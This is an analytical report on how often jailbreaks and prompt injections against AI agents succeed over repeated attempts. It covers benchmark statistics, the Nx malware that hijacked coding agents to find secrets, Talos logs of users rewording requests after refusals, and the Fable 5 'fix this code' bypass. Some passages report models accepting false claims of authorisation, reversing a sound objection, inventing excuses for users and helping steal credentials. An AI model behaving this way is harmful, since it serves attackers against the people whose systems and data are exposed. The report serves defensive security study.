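Fable 5's low attack success rates partly reflect how often it gave no answer. It returned text in 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded at similar rates against all three: 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. PAP's success rates still differed widely, at 0.7%, 3.1% and 9.5% respectively. The researchers conclude that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasive framing.

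The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less reliable than those figures suggest, because the researchers attacked it with a newer model than they used against the other two. They point out that a stronger attacker should have done better everywhere, yet TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. But the newer attacker could have been better only at writing a persuasive request in one attempt. Nobody has rerun the Fable 5 tests with it, so the size of the gap remains uncertain.

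A model first flagged apparent successes during the attack, and a panel of five models from several companies then reviewed them. A success counted if at least four of the five agreed. The panel could remove false alarms but could not recover successes that the first model had missed, so the true success rates may be higher. The panel members also differed widely in how many of the flagged attempts they confirmed, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 20.0% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 66.5%. Fable 5 came out best at every vote threshold, but Opus 4.8 looked worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough.

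Humans checked only small samples. In one sample, about a fifth of the replies the panel had confirmed as harmful opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the requested content. A judge that read only the first lines would have counted these replies as refusals.

The researchers used their own testing tool, so they have an interest in showing that it finds failures and that companies need to test each new version. Using the same panel for all three models limits how much that interest could affect the comparison, but it does not replace an independent repeat. The researchers left out the extra instructions, output filters and monitoring that a commercial product may have. The judges assessed written replies, so the rates do not measure how often a reworded request would get an agent to carry out a harmful action.

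## How success grows with the number of attempts

The rates in the comparison of Claude models show the share of individual attempts that succeed. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a more useful measure is success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. How quickly this probability rises with k depends on how much the targets differ and whether the attacker learns from failures.

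### Independent attempts

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$ and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

While $np$ is small, $P_n$ is close to $np$, so ten attempts give about ten times the chance of one. Later attempts add less, because an earlier one may already have succeeded. An attacker reaches a 50% chance of success after about $0.69/p$ attempts, which is 69 attempts when $p$ is 1% and about 350 when $p$ is 0.2%. If a developer halves $p$, the attacker needs twice as many attempts. That might discourage somebody who types each request by hand, but an automated attacker can make the extra attempts with very little effort.

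The formula also covers a single attempt on each of many targets. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the formula gives an 86% chance that at least one will. Independence is doubtful here, because agents that run the same model on similar mail will tend to resist or obey together. The attacker would still average two successes per thousand inboxes, but most mailings might fail completely while a few succeed against many agents at once.

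In published tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, attacks succeeded a little less often than the formula predicts at ten attempts and far less often at a hundred. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran the tests using attacks that had already worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

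### Scenarios of unequal difficulty

The most likely reason for the gap is that 4.7% is an average over the benchmark's many scenarios. The same agent may be easy to hijack in one scenario and almost impossible to hijack in another.

If half the scenarios are immune and each attempt on the other half has a 9.4% chance of success, the average success rate is still 4.7%. After ten attempts, the attacker would have broken about 63% of the vulnerable half, or 31% of all scenarios. After a hundred, nearly all of the vulnerable half would have been broken, and the total would level off at about 50% because only the immune scenarios would be left.

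This toy case levels off too low, but a small change brings it close to the published figures. If 63% of the scenarios are vulnerable and each attempt on them succeeds 7.5% of the time, the overall success rate is 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The match doesn't prove that 37% of the real scenarios are immune, because scenarios that range gradually from easy to hard could produce a similar curve. A hundred attempts also can't distinguish an immune scenario from one that can be broken once in several thousand attempts. Similar attacks may also tend to fail together, which would flatten the curve too.

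Unequal difficulty always makes the simple formula overestimate. If scenario $s$ falls with probability $p_s$ per attempt, there are $m$ scenarios and $\bar p$ is the average, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\left[1-(1-p_s)^n\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

This holds because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of $p$ (its graph curves upwards), so its average over several values of $p$ is at least as large as its value at their average. Differences between scenarios therefore raise the probability that every attempt fails.

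The Opus 4.5 figures also imply that the success rate per attempt fell as attempts accumulated. The first attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. Between the tenth attempt and the hundredth, cumulative success rose from 33.6% to 63.0%, which requires an average success rate of only about 0.65% per attempt in the scenarios still unbroken. This decline could occur even if the attacks got no worse, because the easy scenarios are broken early and the later attempts go to the hard ones.

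Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains an almost pure example of uneven difficulty across scenarios. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests.) An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. It succeeded in 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, and every success came in the same scenario. If all 14 had been equally difficult, the formula would predict at least one success in about nine of them. The average described none of the scenarios well, because the success rate was about 7.5% in one and zero in the other 13.

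In the same card's coding tests, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, or about 45 times. Those successes came from 13 scenarios, compared with about 27 expected if they had been spread at random.

A scenario may be vulnerable even after a long run of failed attempts. If the true success rate were 1.5% per attempt, an attacker would fail 200 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time.

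### Repeating an attack and revising it

All of these calculations treat the chance of success in a given scenario as fixed. That suits an attacker who sends the same thing again and relies on the randomness of the model's output. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after each failure, so the chance of success changes too. Let $q_i$ be the probability that attempt $i$ succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. Then

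$$P_n = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$$

which is true whether or not the attempts are independent. Unequal difficulty makes $q_i$ fall as the easy targets drop out, while learning makes it rise. A total for 15 or 200 attempts combines the two effects, so on its own it doesn't show how much the attacker learned.

CAISI tested the October 2024 Claude model on five malicious tasks, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. Repeating each attack 25 times without changing it raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

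That is a large increase for an attacker who only resends the attack, but it is much less than the simple formula predicts. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, the probability of failing 25 times in a row would be less than one in a billion. The attack therefore hardly ever worked in the remaining 20% of cases. Those cases may not have been immune, since an attack with a 1% success rate fails 25 times in a row 78% of the time.

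CAISI also reported the tasks separately because they differed so much in success rate and harm. Stealing the files worked much less often than average but would do far more damage than sending the harmless email. An average over the five tasks gives them equal weight. Any benchmark that combines trivial and serious actions into one total has the same problem.

In a separate exercise, attacks tailored to the same model succeeded far more often than the standard ones, so repetition was not the only way to raise the success rate.

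In the 21 scenarios of the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, adaptive attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. The increase may not all come from adaptation, because an attacker with 15 rounds gets 14 more chances as well as feedback.

Under the formula, an attack that works 1% of the time would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. A constant rate of 0.6–1.4% per round would produce totals of 8.3–19.0% without any learning. Repetition alone could therefore account for much of the increase at the upper end of the first-round range, but not at the lower end, where 15 attempts at 0% still give 0%. The first round may also understate what an attacker with only one attempt could do, since an attacker with 15 rounds can use the first to find out how the target responds.

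Separating the two effects requires an attacker that gets 15 attempts but no feedback. Jain and colleagues came close to this in a smaller experiment on memory, where only the attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded. That result is much better evidence for adaptation than the comparison with the first round. A stricter control would give the attacker without memory 15 different attacks prepared in advance, so it could not waste attempts repeating itself.

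Using several attackers can also produce more successful attacks. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model. Fifteen more attempts from a second attacker may therefore achieve more than fifteen more from the first, because the first attacker's new attempts may resemble those that have already failed.

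Results also varied sharply by scenario. Attackers succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they beat Opus 4.6 in 60% of contests and GPT-5.4 in only 7%. Each of the scenario figures comes from only 15 contests, so the uncertainty is wide, at 36–80% for Opus 4.6 and 1–30% for GPT-5.4. Still, about a third of all successful attacks on Opus 4.6 came from that scenario. Across the whole benchmark, the ranking of defenders was only weakly consistent between scenarios, so an overall rate is a poor guide to how well an agent will resist attacks in one particular job.

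### Results for recent models

Anthropic has published multi-attempt figures for several generations of Claude, which vary widely with the kind of work the agent does. Many come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, an attacker hiding instructions in coding scenarios succeeded against the model 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% of the time with 200. For the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17.7% and 70.0%.

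Those results are for models using extended thinking, a mode in which they reason at length before acting. In tests with a graphical interface, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood all 200 attempts in every scenario. Without extended thinking, the attack success rate rose from 0.71% for one attempt to 28.6% for 200.

Results for the next model, Opus 4.6, differed even more between settings. VentureBeat took the figures from the system card that Anthropic published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without additional safeguards. In a graphical interface with extended thinking, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

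The rise from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 78.6% for Opus 4.6 could come from a better attacker, a weaker model or both. After the Opus 4.5 result, Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks for this test because the existing ones no longer succeeded. The test is also small. Later system cards use 14 scenarios for graphical interfaces. If this one did too, 78.6% means that attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios and 57.1% means that they succeeded in 8, so a single scenario changes the result by about 7 percentage points.

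Anthropic reported results for Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The benchmark builds on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), and at the time it contained 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments. Their success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%.

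Other companies' models did much worse. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best of them, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in it, but the choice of safeguards did not favour Anthropic's models. Gray Swan tested Claude without additional safeguards and tested the other models through their public services, which may have included some.

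The following table applies the simple formula to these results.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
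| Opus 5, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every row, as expected if scenarios differ in difficulty. Rounding affects the smallest rates, but even if the true one-attempt rate for Opus 5 were 0.15%, the formula would give 2.2%, which is still too high.

The formula is much more accurate when successes are very rare. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on an enlarged version of the newer benchmark. Five of about 7,100 runs ended in a successful attack, a rate of 0.07%. At that rate, the formula predicts a 0.7% chance of success within ten attempts and just over 1.0% within 15, close to the published figures of 0.7% and 1.0%. The formula doesn't account for levelling off, but with so few successes none is visible yet.

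Fable 5.1's overall attack success rate was low, but it differed between settings. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time in graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% where the agent used other tools. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time overall against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, although the model had not changed. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and had switched on Anthropic's usual blocking classifiers. When one of these classifiers flags a request as related to cyberattacks, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

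This switch to an older model had a much larger effect in the coding tests. In July, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of 40 scenarios. In September it succeeded in 27, but Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that received a valid response. The switch probably explains most of the increase, since Shade had succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 in July. A safeguard against one kind of misuse made another kind of attack easier. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

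Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and broke all 40 scenarios. The older attacker had succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in July. Anthropic calls the new test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on. Outsiders could rarely practise this way, so the result is better read as a stress test than as a forecast.

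A defence can greatly reduce an attacker's success rate per attempt and still fail against many attempts. Anthropic added probes to Opus 5, which inspect the results of tool calls for hidden instructions before the model acts on them. The probes cut the success rate of Shade, the stronger attacker, from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but Shade still succeeded in all 40 scenarios when it had 200 attempts at each. To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once below 10% over 200 independent attempts, a defence would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%.

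Against Fable 5.1, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the probes and 12.80% with them, but the number of scenarios it broke fell only from 38 to 36. Without the probes, every success came through the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. This suggests that Fable 5.1 is much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8, but the two groups of requests are not directly comparable because the classifier had kept those that looked most like cyberattacks away from Fable 5.1. The difference hardly matters to the user, since the same product carries out the action whichever model answered.

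Anthropic also tests agents that use a web browser, with ten attempts in each scenario. In July, attackers broke Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129 scenarios and Opus 5 in 11. With auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, they broke Opus 4.8 in one scenario and Opus 5 in none. The probes did much worse against the stronger version of Shade, but that attacker used different attacks and had 200 attempts per scenario, so these results don't show how auto mode would do against it.

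Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November 9.

### What counts as one attempt

The word "attempt" covers quite different things in these tests.

| Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's repetition test | The same attack, run again | 25 |
| Jain and colleagues' benchmark | A new message, written after seeing the earlier replies | 15 |
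| Gray Swan's two benchmarks | An attack from a prepared collection | 100 in the older one, 15 in the newer |
| Shade in coding, 2026 | An attack by a program trained on the same scenarios against earlier models | 200 per scenario |
| Anthropic's browser test, September 2026 | A prepared attack, first developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario |

In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker can learn about the target from each of its 15 attempts. Gray Swan's benchmark uses 15 attacks that people wrote earlier, and the result of one has no effect on the next. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models, so a low first-attempt success rate there means the model has resisted attacks that had worked elsewhere. A low first-attempt rate in Jain and colleagues' benchmark reflects an attacker that has only just started.

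Shade is harder to classify. Anthropic presents its coding results as results for adaptive attackers, and the attacker learned from earlier Claude models in the same scenarios, but Gray Swan then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. The results therefore show how well what it learned from older models works against a new one. An attacker who could also learn from the new model might do better.

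The same test runs can give very different success rates depending on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. In Shade's tests of Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, almost a third.

Gray Swan collected attacks in competitions against particular models, which also complicates comparisons. Those models usually do worse on the resulting benchmark because people tailored some of the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore said in its July card that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not directly comparable with the others. In September it left out the models that had been targets in the recent competitions.

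Gray Swan discovered that some Claude 5 runs marked "without thinking" had allowed the models to think, and the September card corrects the settings. In the graphical-interface test, the attack success rate for Opus 5 without thinking rose from 0.39% of attempts in July to 3.57% in September. The new figure also reflects the change in classifiers, so the error may not account for all of the difference.

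It is unclear which kinds of attack the best-known figures for Opus 4.5 (4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%) cover. Gray Swan reported one set of results for indirect prompt injections and another that added jailbreaks and instructions typed directly to the model, with higher success rates in the combined set. The Decoder describes the three figures as results for prompt injection, which could refer to either set. They can still be compared with the formula because they all come from the same test, but comparing them with the 2.0% for Opus 5 would not reliably measure progress.

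None of these tests stops an attacker for trying too often. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. A simple extension of the formula shows how much detection could matter. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability $d$ of getting the attacker shut out for good. An attacker who never gives up then succeeds eventually with probability

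$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

Without detection, an attacker who keeps trying has a 100% chance of eventually succeeding, as long as the chance $p$ that each attempt succeeds is above zero. If $p$ is 1% and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the attacker excluded, the chance of eventual success is about 50%. If each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker excluded, it falls to about 9%, even though nine out of ten failures still go unnoticed.

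## Recorded cases of rewording after a refusal

In controlled tests, researchers set the number of attempts in advance and record every reply. Evidence from real attacks is less complete and comes from stolen files, exposed logs and the conflicting accounts of people in a dispute. It often shows that a request changed after a refusal, but rarely shows why.

### The Nx malware

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript software. People download it about 4.6 million times a week from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On August 26, 2025, an attacker used a flaw in the project's automated workflows to steal the credential for publishing Nx packages. The attacker published malicious versions for four hours, according to *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account (Strumpflohner, 2025).

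Ordinary code did most of the theft, without AI. It collected access keys from the places where programmers usually keep them, then uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The malware also looked for three AI coding agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q). If it found one, it switched off the step in which the agent asks permission before acting, then prompted the agent to list files that might contain secrets. Ordinary code then read the listed files and added them to the upload.

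The agent received this request as if its owner had typed it, so the request was an attempted jailbreak and not an indirect prompt injection, even though the real owner knew nothing about it.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* gives the most detailed account of how the agents responded. Wiz, a security firm, collected data on more than a thousand of the roughly 1,700 users whose secrets the malware had published. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents installed. Claude rejected the request in almost a quarter of its interactions. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini rejected the request less often.

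Many other attempts failed without a refusal. Some agents had no credit or no valid login, and default limits on which folders Gemini could use stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many more cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz found that the AI component exfiltrated data in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 or so files it helped steal contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000.

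GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found a similar result, with only 95 of 366 targeted systems (26%) having written the requested list of files. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because Wiz does not say whether its share refers to all victims or only to those with an AI agent, and an agent can write a list that contains nothing useful. GitGuardian also found agents on only 33% of the affected systems, so the two firms probably counted differently.

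GitGuardian thinks refusals explain many of the missing lists, and reports that some agents said they would not run commands that looked like credential harvesting. But an expired login could also cause a missing list. Wiz's rejection rate is better evidence of how often the models refused, because it comes from the agents' replies.

### Whether refusals shaped the later versions

The attacker changed the request to the agents several times during the evening. *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025) counted 19 malicious package versions released in just over two hours, examined 11 of them and found at least four wordings. Wiz identified at least three payloads across the versions. The first wording listed the kinds of valuable file to look for. About 80 minutes after the first release, a new wording presented the job as an authorised security test. Later wordings dropped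 that claim and described a routine file search.

The attacker could have learned from the refusals. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that the uploaded bundle included the agents' outputs along with the stolen keys. Anyone who opened a bundle could see whether the agent had refused and what reason it gave.

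The attacker seems to have tried a claim of permission, seen it fail and removed it. Wiz's data partly support this, because Wiz linked the mention of security testing to refusals on victims' computers.

However, McCarty's attempts to reproduce the attack suggest that the attacker was not reading the refusals carefully. Claude refused the first wording every time and accepted the claim of permission every time. The next wording, without the claim, worked in only two of ten runs, mostly because the agent searched only the current folder and found nothing there. If victims' agents behaved the same way, the attacker abandoned a wording that worked for one that usually failed.

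Neither source settles the question. McCarty used one Mac and a small number of runs, and Claude may have changed since the attack. Wiz had data from real victims but doesn't give a refusal rate for each wording. Wiz lists one version under the claim of permission, while McCarty lists it under the routine search. Wiz also assigns the first wording to another version that, by McCarty's timestamps, came out more than 20 minutes after the second wording appeared. If that is right, the attacker did not move steadily from one wording to the next.

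The attacker had other reasons to change the malware. The target widened from cryptocurrency wallets to configuration files in general, which required a different request. Gooding and colleagues noticed that the malware in the main Nx package allowed the agents ten times as much time and output as the malware in the related packages. The higher limits would help with agents that were slow or produced long output, but not with refusals. McCarty concluded that the attacker had planned little and was testing on real victims. The order of the versions suggests some kind of tuning, but it does not prove that refusals drove it.

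A computer usually ran whichever version it had installed, so each new wording reached a new group of victims. The attacker made many first attempts rather than repeated attempts against one target, and could revise the message between versions, as a sender of mass email can between mailings.

### Prompt logs from criminals' computers

Logs with both sides of a conversation are better evidence of what people do after a refusal. AI coding agents often keep such logs on the computers where they run. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of a large collection of logs and related files from people who had used AI for malicious or doubtful purposes.

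Most of these users relied on simple methods. They said they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a security contest or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. The models often accepted these claims without asking for proof. Some users divided a risky job between several sessions and files. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks. This fits the tests of recent Claude models, in which fixed disguises almost never worked but false claims of a professional purpose sometimes did.

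In the clearest case of a model abandoning its refusal, a man was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. He asked the model whether this was legal. It objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the message implied a relationship that might not exist. He disputed the law, and the model conceded some points but kept its main objection. He then claimed, without verification, that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site, and the model completely reversed its assessment.

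The model also invented an explanation for the evidence against him. Some of the data sets carried the names of other companies, and the model suggested that these were only internal labels. He had not said so, and had elsewhere described the data sets as separate audiences from other sources. The model's memory of the conversation did not prevent this, because it explained away the details that contradicted its claim.

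Sometimes the model kept refusing, but started too late. Another user wanted software for flooding a target with traffic from many machines at once, and said it was for testing the defences of a home network. The model asked some questions about the target and then built the software. It began to object when the conversation showed that almost 2,000 Android televisions were connecting to the system. The user repeatedly insisted that these were simulated, and the model kept objecting, but the basic software was already working.

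In a third case, the attacker changed the model instead of the wording. A Spanish-speaking user had given an agent the standing role of a criminal hacker and asked it to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The model refused, and after a long time trying to persuade it, the user switched to a model without safety training, which did the work quickly. The agent then copied one application's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. Success within k attempts against one model therefore measures only part of the risk, because an attacker can try a different model next.

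When inexperienced users asked models to test a company's systems, the models often demanded proof of authorisation, such as a link to the bug bounty or a written agreement. One model offered to confirm flaws without changing anything, but refused to create or delete data on a live system even if the bounty allowed it. Sometimes, though, users got a model to continue just by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

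Other operations produced hardly any refusals. The operators of a system called Hephaestus divided intrusions between more than a dozen specialised agents, gave none of them the whole objective, and described each job in neutral terms. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected, although the system broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Another user had saved a general claim of permission in an agent's long-term memory, so it carried over to every new session. Someone searching the logs for refusals would miss both cases.

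### Whose logs these are

Talos could study these people because they had made mistakes, so the collection probably contains too few users who delete their records or protect their servers. Careful attackers may also use more elaborate methods, so the absence of sophisticated encoding from the logs is weak evidence that nobody uses it. But a careful attacker has no reason to use an elaborate method if a simple claim works.

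The records have a second bias, towards attempts that succeeded. Somebody who succeeds leaves months of conversation and a working system for investigators to study, but they have little reason to look further at a short log from somebody who gave up after one refusal and produced no malicious software. Talos also chose its examples to show a range of activity, not to represent the typical user.

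For these reasons, the logs cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Talos writes that most of the users could get models to comply, but this is not a share of a known number of requests, and the logs come from several models. Some of the users may not have been attackers. Talos judged that one well-organised user was probably a legitimate researcher and found mixed evidence about another, so a claim of permission that looks like a jailbreak in a log may have been true.

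The logs are better evidence about particular events. They show one model dropping a well-founded objection after a single false statement and another refusing until the user went elsewhere. These observations hold whether or not the user was typical.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a reworded request contributed to the temporary withdrawal of two commercial models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

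Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She writes in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when the researchers asked for that instead. They then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs.

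Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a repair shows where the flaw was, which could help an attacker. Anthropic later said that in one case Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On June 12 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, barred anyone outside the United States, and any foreign national inside it, from accessing either model without an export licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison's script, which sent Fable a short message every minute, recorded the loss of access at 9:59 that evening, Washington time.

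The government gave more than one reason. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. In the letter, as described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon was serious by definition. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

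People close to the company deny that. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that officials gave no details in their first call and asked for Fable's removal within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Officials told the same outlet that the company had dismissed their concerns. No public record settles what the two sides said in those calls.

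Anthropic replied to the technical charge the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than a wide range. It said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that withdrawing a model for this reason would set a standard no leading developer could meet, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak.

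Anthropic later tested the claim about other models and found that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, in its own defence, but about 100 security professionals also wrote in an open letter that other companies' models, some of them Chinese, could review code for flaws in much the same way.

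Moussouris went further and denied that there had been a bypass. Programmers who defend systems have to find flaws, repair them and check the repairs, and she thought Fable had simply done that job. She argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, but she said the company was not paying her. She also sat on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

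The disagreement is partly about whether the two requests amounted to the same thing. If fixing the code gave the researchers what the refused review would have given them, a small change of wording defeated the safeguard. But if fixing code is a different and legitimate task, the first refusal may have been the mistake. Anthropic took a position between these two. It had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it said the reworded request had bypassed only that margin.

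This explanation fits what Moussouris described, but it does not fully address the government's worry, because somebody else might have obtained more than the testers in the demonstration did. However, Anthropic says that outside organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a method that worked broadly.

Officials relied on more than the demonstration. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

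### How access returned

On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, almost three weeks after the suspension.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique and does not show how well the classifier would work against someone who rewords a request after it is blocked. Lutnick said only that officials had evaluated the risks the models now presented, and according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was unclear which changes had persuaded them.

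Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws as Fable and write the same demonstration. A user who triggers the block may therefore still get much the same help, unless Opus 4.8 also refuses. The classifier limits what people can do with Fable's greater abilities, but Anthropic had argued that the reported technique never used those abilities.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's results before and after the change. On a test of software work, the restored version completed 54.8% of tasks, down about 10 percentage points from June. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks that involved diagnosing faults in running systems, where the completion rate fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On a test of agents doing professional office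 work, the scores were almost identical, at 43.6% before and 43.3% after.

This kind of comparison cannot prove that the classifier caused the fall, but the pattern is what one would expect if many debugging requests were going to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had also predicted it. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that routine debugging was the daily work of defence, and that most organisations would never qualify for access to Mythos.

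### Who sees the refusal

An agent's refusal goes to whoever sent the request. On the computers infected through Nx, the malware sent the requests and ran the agent in the background, so Claude could refuse to look for a programmer's keys without the programmer learning of the request. The refusal was a sign that the computer was infected, but the malware sent it to the attacker along with the stolen data. Wiz and GitGuardian found the refusals later, when they examined the uploads. Socket, Gooding and colleagues' company, had flagged the malicious packages by scanning their code, which did not depend on any agent's reply.

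Attackers could also see what the agents had done. The man with the bulk email system had counts of messages delivered, returned and opened. The user who wanted to flood targets with traffic could watch machines connect. The Nx attacker only had to check GitHub for new repositories.

Anthropic hid one set of Fable 5's safeguards from users at launch, then apologised and made them visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) on June 11, it said that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that hiding them had let it release the model sooner. Moussouris said in July that even the presence or absence of a denial probably leaks information.

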